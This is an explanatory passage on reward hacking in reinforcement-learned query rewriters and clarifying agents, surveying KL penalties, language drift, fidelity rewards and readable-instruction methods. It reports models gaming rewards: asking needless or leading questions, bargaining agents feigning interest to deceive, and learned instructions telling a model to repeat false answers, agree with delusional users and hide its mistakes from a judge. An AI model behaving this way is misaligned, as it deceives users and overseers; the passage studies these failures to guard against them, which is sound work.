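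A real person could often say where they live even if their original query left it out, so the unknown rate may be too high. But more information didn't always help. GPT-5.2's score fell slightly from two questions to three, even though its chance of getting no usable reply halved.

A question's usefulness also depends on when it is asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studied agents carrying out long tasks and found that information about the goal helped only in roughly the first tenth of a task, while information about the inputs could still help about halfway through. In 300 sessions without scripted questions, models asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked anything. A well-timed question may save time overall. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes a model trained to ask when it is unsure, which completed more tasks in shorter conversations.

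### People check less after being asked

The penalties for asking questions in these experiments account for the time questions take, but not for how they affect the way people treat the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received it straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one offered a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one week.

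| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People accepted more of the correct recommendations, which is a benefit, but they also accepted more of the faulty ones. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the error was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. In both cases, the recommendation broke a requirement shown on the screen.

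Participants who answered questions got suggestions that matched their preferences, while the others got a random choice between the options. The first group may have accepted more suggestions partly because they liked them better, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of being asked. Either way, a user's approval is weaker evidence for the acceptance test when the system has just asked them what they want.

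### Can clarification be gamed?

A reward for asking good questions can be flawed in the same ways as a reward for good rewrites. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write realistic conversation, using a small AI judge to provide the reward. The models learned several tricks that raised their scores, including asking unnecessary clarifying questions. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge.

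Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that helps simulated shop and airline customers. Without the model, the agent completed 15.4% of the tasks. Success fell to 13.2% when a judge rewarded questions that looked good, and rose to 17.8% when the reward measured how much the customer's reply raised the model's estimated probability of the customer's true goal. These are small differences on 165 tasks, but they suggest that questions that look good to a judge may not help the agent complete its task.

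Their better reward also had a weakness. If the simulated customer reveals its goal in reply to any question, "Can you tell me more?" can earn as much reward as a careful question. Training then does little to teach the model to ask better questions, much as ActiveQA could earn reward with one meaningless question. The team therefore made the simulated customer stricter, so that it gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

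*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that earned higher rewards when its simulated user varied its replies less, even though the agent's real ability got worse. Agents might also get around a limit on questions by packing several into one message, so *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) counts each question separately.

Leading questions are harder to catch. Suppose the system asks the person with the bike, "Would you like to know whether trains between Leeds and York take bikes?" Many people would say yes, because that is part of what they want to know. The user has now agreed to an easier question. A full answer passes the answer, acceptance and support tests if it is judged against the question the user agreed to.

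The invented scores from the train example show why training might favour this. The honest rewrite had a reward and a true value of 0.60 each, while the easier question had a reward of 0.80 and a true value of 0.35. If 60% of users agree to the easier question and the rest get the honest rewrite, the average reward rises to 0.72 and the average true value falls to 0.45.

Asking leading questions wouldn't increase the reward in most of the experiments described here, because the simulated user has a fixed goal and the reward depends on reaching it. It could increase the reward when that reward is a click, a rating or the lack of a follow-up question. Zheng and colleagues' questions were not leading, since each gave the advantages and drawbacks of two options, but people still checked the results less carefully. None of these studies tested whether a trained system learns to lead real users.

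BACE's design offers some protection against leading questions, because the model that writes its questions doesn't change during reinforcement learning. The reward can make BACE ask more often, but it can't train the model to write new leading questions. The reward could still favour any leading questions that the model already writes.

Another option is to change what the reward measures. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyses a system that selects posts and earns reward for clicks. The system can earn more reward by changing its users' opinions, for instance if more emotional users click more predictably. The paper proposes instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Similarly, a system that asks questions could have its answer scored against what the user wanted before the first question.

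### When users change their minds

Scoring against the original intent works only if that intent stays the same. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks such as coding, arithmetic and database queries into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. For example, the user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another. The model has to complete the final version of the task, which the user never restates in full.

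When eight recent models received the final version in a single message, they fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks. After the conversations with the most changes, they solved 18% to 26%. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.469 for a conversation with changes, and 0.734 for an equally long conversation without changes.

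Zhang and colleagues call this failure intent drift, and it resembles the crepe cake case. The recipe videos in that user's history were once good evidence of what the user wanted, but newer searches had replaced them as evidence. The support test should therefore be whether the user's words or actions *still* support an addition.

The team's system, StateForge, keeps a list of current requirements and deletes withdrawn ones, along with any conclusions that depend on them. It raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model the correct final list raised it to 0.549, still well below the score for a single message. The list may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the team could not show that StateForge beat a simple recap with the same computing budget.

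In a separate test with one model and live tools, the partial-credit score fell by 0.103 when simulated users changed their minds, but the gap disappeared when the user restated the whole request at the end. A system could prompt this by asking, "So you want the later train now, and no longer need a bike space?" The changes were scripted, though, and real people may be vaguer about what they have dropped.

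Leading questions are harder to define when the user's intent can change. A shopper who learns that no linen blazer meets all their conditions may decide that cotton will do. True value should then be measured against the new wish, because a reward based on the original request would penalise a question that helped. But if the system steered the shopper towards cotton because it handles cotton searches better, measuring against the new wish would reward the steering.

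*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that philosophers still disagree about which preference changes are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift what people want, relative to how their preferences would have developed under a reference system. If the system asks questions, its users could be compared with people who were asked a neutral question.

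A company could run that comparison by asking a random group of users an open question, such as "What else matters to you?", and asking the rest the trained system's question. If the trained system's question leads many more people to make requests the system answers well, it may be steering them, or it may just be better at helping them recognise what they want. To tell which, the company would have to ask both groups later whether they got what they needed.

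## What keeps a rewriter faithful, and at what cost?

Companies can't ask users about every search, so designers also try to train rewriters to stay faithful. Most of their training methods prevent only one kind of bad rewrite, and some also discourage good ones.

### A penalty for unlikely wording

The most common method penalises a rewriter for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same rewriter before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. For a rewriter it becomes

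$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(f(q)\mid q_0)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q\mid q_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q\mid q_0)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is large when the rewriter often produces queries that the reference model would hardly ever write, and $\beta$ sets the price.

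This objective has an exact solution, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain reward hacking. For any two rewrites $q_1$ and $q_2$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(q_1)}{\pi^*(q_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{R_1-R_2}{\beta}\right).$$

In the invented train example, the easier question about bikes received a reward of 0.80 and the honest rewrite 0.60. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model assigns the two equal probability, the trained rewriter will choose the easier question $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times as often. A garbled query that is a million times less likely than the honest rewrite under the reference model would need a reward 1.38 higher to become equally common, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

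The penalty is very good at stopping gibberish but much weaker against a fluent question that isn't the user's. It offers some protection because the reference model also receives the original query, and a good paraphraser would assign the easier question a lower probability than the honest one. But the easier question would have to be more than 7.4 times less likely for the penalty to outweigh the reward. ActiveQA's paraphraser was already dropping details before it received any reward, so a penalty for diverging from that model would have done little to stop it.

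*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps hacking rare only if the reference model rarely hacks and the permitted change is small. Yuan and colleagues trained their rewriters with a KL penalty, and one rewriter still added Drake's name to the search for who wrote "God's Plan".

A larger $\beta$ protects better against exploitative rewrites but also weakens the incentive to learn honest ones. With $\beta=1$, the easier question's advantage shrinks from a factor of 7.4 to 1.2, but the honest rewrite's advantage over the unchanged query, which earned 0.50, also shrinks, from 2.7 to 1.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this trade-off. A learned reward is most accurate for text like that used to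 build it, so staying close to such text keeps the reward reliable but limits what the policy can learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds that the method needs a reasonably good reference model or proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and reports that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped it.

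### Agents that stopped speaking English

Research on language drift, in which trained agents abandon human language, gives a better idea of what such penalties achieve. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. When they updated both agents at once, the conversations diverged from human language, so they trained one agent against a fixed partner that imitated people, and followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on human dialogues.

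That kept the agent's English usable. People could bargain with it, and few seemed to realise it was a machine. But the agent also learned to mislead, feigning interest in items that were worthless to it so that it could later give them up as a concession.

A rewriter always works with a fixed answering system, $f$, which removes one source of drift. ActiveQA drifted anyway, probably because BiDAF would return an answer to a mangled question just as it would to a normal one.

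In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift more directly. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the English was free to change, much like a rewritten query. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
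|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training on the German alone more than halved the English score. The first agent also tended to repeat the same word until the team capped its messages at the length of the French.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the likely-English reward with an invented example. An agent that wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" could send "democracy is a political system", which is perfect English, as long as its partner knows what it stands for. The picture reward is meant to prevent this by also requiring the message to match a photograph of the scene. In the experiment, however, most of the improvement in the English came from the likely-English reward, and the picture reward added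 about two points. Neither reward made the German worse, and it improved both times.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a picture-guessing game to test whether people could still understand agents after reward training. A speaker described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. With captions from a model that had received no reward, people chose correctly 78% of the time. After reward training, this fell to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the speaker produced messages like "it is camping camping". A KL penalty restored grammatical sentences but raised human success only to 69%. With a fixed listener during training, human success reached 75%.

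Their best method kept the captioning model frozen. The model generated 20 candidates, and reinforcement learning trained only the part that chose among them. People then picked the right picture 86% of the time. The same approach would suit rewriters, since most of ActiveQA's gain came from choosing among answers. However, it works only if the frozen model produces a good candidate.

Even choosing among existing messages can go wrong. In a further test, the speaker chose among captions that people had written, so every message was fluent and true. As the researchers let training change more of the speaker and listener, the agents' success rose from 88% to 96%, while human success fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The trained listener still chose correctly because the two agents had attached some extra meaning to the sentence.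 Checks on grammar or truth would not detect this problem, which Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copied the agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, then had the original imitate the copy's messages, and repeated the cycle. This reduced drift and improved task performance.

A recent proof seems to suggest that faithful language must reduce performance, though these results don't. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that any limit on a model's drift from human language also limits the reward it can reach. Sullivan and Koller point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. When its developers penalised the mixing, the model became more readable but performed worse.

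The proof depends on how Sullivan and Koller measure drift. They use $\text{KL}(P_{\text{human}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows without limit as a model stops using a wording that people sometimes use. Suppose people word a question in two ways, equally often. A rewriter that uses the first wording 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.6, and this rises towards infinity as the second wording disappears, even if every query is good English. The usual training penalty reverses the direction, using $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P_{\text{human}})$, and could never exceed 0.69 in this case. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rewriter must lose reward to write clearly. Sullivan and Koller didn't test it experimentally, and they say it doesn't establish how large the loss is in practice.

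Their experiments on school arithmetic compared reinforcement learning with training on worked examples. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of two small models harder for other models to follow. It had almost no such effect on a third, which could already solve many of the problems. If the same holds for rewriting, drift should be worst when the starting model can't yet write a useful query.

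### Fluent questions that nobody asked

Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix ActiveQA's language. They worked at the investment company Vanguard, where customers might see the rewrites. They first kept ActiveQA's network and changed the training. Penalizing repeated words stopped the network from learning well, and adding a fluency reward didn't improve the questions much.

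They then replaced the network with T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They trained it on paraphrases and on pairs of badly formed and well-formed questions, then rewarded it for BiDAF's answers on the same quiz clues. It learned almost three times faster than ActiveQA and reached an F1 of 0.37, close to ActiveQA's 0.38.

Fluency improved, but only slightly. A separate model trained on human ratings gave the stored clues an average score of 0.03 out of 1 and the reward-trained rewrites 0.11, and 71% of those rewrites still fell in the lowest category. Reinforcement learning had again made the wording worse than it was after paraphrase training. The repetitions came back when training went on too long.

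The most fluent rewrites were often the least faithful. One clue asks for a Nobel Prize winner:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Stored clue | 1909 nobel prize winner failed entrance exams univ bologna , italy |
| T5 before the reward | A question beginning "How to prove that", about a winner who failed exams at "the University of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy" |
| T5 after the reward | What 1909 nobel prize winner failed entrance exams univ bologna, italy? |

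The middle version is almost perfect English, but it asks how to prove something instead of who the person was, and it puts the university in a different country. A clue about a Jackie Chan film set in the Old West became "Can the 2000 film Jackie Chan's Old West be funnier?", which treats a description of the film as its title. BiDAF answered all of these versions correctly because they kept the keywords.

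Fluency measures how likely a sentence is, but a likely sentence can have little to do with the query it replaced. In the Nobel example, the answer reward did more than the fluency training to keep the rewrite faithful, because it taught the rewriter that these clues usually ask for a name.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with real customers' queries. A fixed classifier sorted the queries by what the customer wanted, and staff had labelled the correct categories. The classifier was right on 60.1% of the original queries, 58.8% of the fluent rewrites and 62.1% of the rewrites made after the rewriter had trained on the classifier's results. These differences are small, but the training probably helped because a label for what the customer wanted is closer to true value than word overlap is.

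### Paying for the same meaning

Designers can also reward a rewriter for keeping the meaning, most simply by scoring how similar the rewrite is to the original query. Word overlap can be a poor measure of whether the meaning is kept. By token F1, "Can you take a bike on trains from Leeds to York?" scores 0.70 against the original question about Sunday trains, even though it drops "Sundays". "Men's eau de toilette" is a faithful rewrite of "perfume for men" but scores 0. A similarity score from a neural network would do better on the perfume, but dropping "Sundays" could still lower it only slightly. Adding a similarity reward also made WeFair much less accurate.

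Another option is to compare the *result* with the original request. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, did this with Promptist, a rewriter for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its reward was

$$R=\underbrace{A(\text{new image})-A(\text{old image})}_{\text{beauty}}+\underbrace{\min(20\,s-5.6,\;0)}_{\text{fidelity}}-\underbrace{0.2\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q\mid q_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q\mid q_0)}}_{\text{KL penalty}}$$

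where $A$ is a model's rating of how attractive an image is, and $s$ measures how well the new image matches the user's original words, according to a model called CLIP. The fidelity term is zero once $s$ reaches 0.28. Below that, each drop of 0.01 costs 0.2, so the rewriter can't earn anything by being more faithful than necessary.

On a set of real users' prompts, the average attractiveness rating rose from 5.47 to 6.26, while the average match fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Applied to those averages, the formula gives a gain of 0.79 for attractiveness and a loss of 0.40 for fidelity. The rewriter gave up some fidelity because the gain in attractiveness outweighed the loss in the reward. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 close enough, and prompts written by experienced users also scored 0.26.

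In the examples, the rewriter added "digital Art", the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski and other style terms to "A rabbit is wearing a space suit". It added "digital painting" and "concept art" to "The roof is wet from the rain", so a user who wanted a photograph of a wet roof would get a painting. The team admits that its training prompts favour artwork over realistic photographs, and that long rewrites sometimes gave attractive but misleading images. People generally preferred the new images, but they were judging which images were more pleasing, so their votes don't measure whether the images matched the user's request.

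Later work has kept the basic design. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reuses Promptist's beauty and fidelity scores, with a KL penalty to keep prompts readable. *PRISM* (2026) scores meaning, beauty and likely human preference separately, then combines them into one number. Combining such scores means deciding how much drift from the user's meaning to accept for a given gain in beauty.

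For the train question, the price is easy to work out. Subtract a drift score $D$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. Suppose the easier question has a drift of 0.7 and the honest rewrite has none. The honest rewrite then wins if

$$0.60>0.80-0.7\lambda,$$

so $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.29. Real detectors miss things. If this one catches only 40% of drift, the easier question's average penalty falls to $0.28\lambda$, and $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.71.

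Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose this one gives 20% of honest rewrites a drift score of 0.7 by mistake.

| Detector | Average drift score, honest rewrite | Average drift score, easier question | Weight that makes the honest rewrite best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all drift | 0 | 0.70 | Above 0.29 |
| Catches 40% | 0 | 0.28 | Above 0.71 |
| Catches 40%, with false alarms | 0.14 | 0.28 | None |

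In the last row, the honest rewrite beats the easier question only if $\lambda$ is above 1.43. But copying the original query earns 0.50 with no risk of a penalty, and the honest rewrite beats that only if $\lambda$ is below 0.71. No value of $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so training will favour either the easier question or copying the original query.

This arithmetic also assumes that the detector misses drift at random. If it never detects a missing day of the week, rewrites that drop the day go unpenalized however large the penalty weight is, and the rewriter will learn to produce them. A better detector therefore helps more than a bigger penalty. WeFair's strict exact-match reward does not need a detector.

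### Rules against known tricks

Designers can forbid a trick they have seen, as LinkedIn's team did with copying. *QREF*, the rewriter inside a deep search agent, has a similar rule for broken searches.

At each step, its designers list the names and other items that the agent needs to find. They run both the agent's own queries and the rewritten ones. An item counts as found if at least 30% of a query's top ten results mention it. Each item then earns a score:

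| Agent's own queries | Rewritten queries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it | Found it | +1.0 |
| Found it | Found it | +0.1 |
| Missed it | Missed it | −0.2 |
| Found it | Missed it | −0.8 |

The reward is the average over all the items. The average alone would barely penalize giving up. If the agent's queries had found nothing, a rewriter that also returned nothing would lose only 0.2. The extra rule sets the reward to −1 if the output is empty or unreadable, or if the average is negative and at least half of the rewritten queries return no results.

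The rule does not apply to a batch with a positive average. Suppose there are four items and the agent's queries found one. If the rewrites find that item and one other, the average is $(0.1+1.0-0.2-0.2)/4=0.175$, even if half the rewritten queries returned nothing. This exemption seems sensible, since an occasional failed search does little harm.

The trained rewriter raised the accuracy of an agent called WebSailor from 10.8% to 17.6% on BrowseComp, a set of very hard search questions. The share of rewritten queries that produced no useful evidence fell from 71% before reinforcement learning to 39% after it. The main results don't include a version without the −1 rule, so they don't show how much the rule contributed.

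The penalty for losing items may do more for faithfulness, because a rewrite that goes off topic will usually lose something the original query found. The team reports that rewriting cut the share of query batches that omitted a key detail to about a third. QREF also tells its rewriter not to add answers from its own knowledge. The reward described above doesn't enforce that instruction and may work against it, since putting a suspected name in the query is a good way to get results that mention it.

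Rules like these are cheap and hard to argue with, but somebody has to notice the trick first, as TikTok's team did with padding.

### Instructions that people can read

Biddulph and Carroll tried to expose unknown tricks with a method that doesn't change the model's weights. One language model does a task while a second reads the results and revises the first model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. The method keeps the revisions that raise the reward. Because it optimises system prompts rather than users' queries, its value for rewriting is still untested.

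They used three tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. The first was the set of multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. In the second, users asked about delusional ideas, and the model earned reward for agreeing, but only with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The judge read the criticism, so the model could score better by hiding its mistakes.

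The instructions that emerged were often explicit. In one version of the first task, the hint was an earlier wrong answer from the model. The best instructions described a reward that "prioritizes consistency over accuracy" and told the model to repeat the earlier answer even if it was false. The model did so on 94% of the questions with hints. It earned a reward of 0.86 but scored 0.40 by the standard the researchers cared about.

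The researchers measured how visible the tricks were by the share of flaw-exploiting responses in which an AI judge found the trick stated outright, which they call the monitor's recall. When exploits were frequent, recall was higher for written instructions than for trained models' reasoning in all three tasks. The study's AI judges agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels.

Readable instructions can also be edited. Another model deleted only the lines that described the trick. Exploits became less common and true reward rose, while the flawed reward fell, as it should. But that model knew which trick to look for, and a person reading the instructions for the first time might not.

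This approach gives up some performance. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched reinforcement learning, although searching for instructions took far fewer model runs. In most runs, the researchers asked the second model to look for exploits because it seemed reluctant to suggest them. In rare cases, the instructions produced an exploit without describing it.

Applied to a rewriter, the method might produce an instruction such as "leave out days of the week", which a designer could spot and delete. But the instructions only need to mention what the model wouldn't do without them. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever it was told, so the instructions didn't need to discourage self-criticism. Similarly, a rewriter that drops details by habit could keep dropping them under instructions that look harmless.

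### Letting the user check

The user who asked a question is best placed to notice when a rewrite has changed it. Chen and colleagues suggest showing users the rewrite so they can confirm what they meant, but judged ActiveQA's language too strange for this. The researchers did not test whether users would notice a wrong rewrite.

In the closest evidence, a study by Zheng and colleagues, people often accepted recommendations that broke a requirement shown on their screen. Users may just as easily overlook that "Sundays" was dropped from their query, since nothing on the page marks the missing word. Showing the removed words crossed out would probably help more than showing only the new query.

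Many honest rewrites are also unsuitable to show users, who would learn little from a list of keywords or an invented encyclopedia entry. The system could show a plain summary of what it searched for, but that summary would be another rewrite and could also be wrong.

Running the original query alongside the rewrite gives some protection without needing the user's attention. It requires an extra search, and it doesn't help if the system uses the same flawed score to choose between the answers. In the train example, a judge that gives the original question 0.50 and the easier one 0.80 will still pick the easier one. A separate check against the original request, like Taobao's, is safer.

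Improving the fixed system removes much of the reason for odd wording. ActiveQA's successors gained nothing once BERT replaced BiDAF. But a better search engine wouldn't stop a rewriter from asking the easier question about bikes, because the judge would still overrate the answer. To prevent that, designers have to repair the reward. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using their readable instructions to find its flaws. In the word task, the instructions revealed that the model's own comments could sway the judge, and the remedy was to remove those comments before the judge read the answer.
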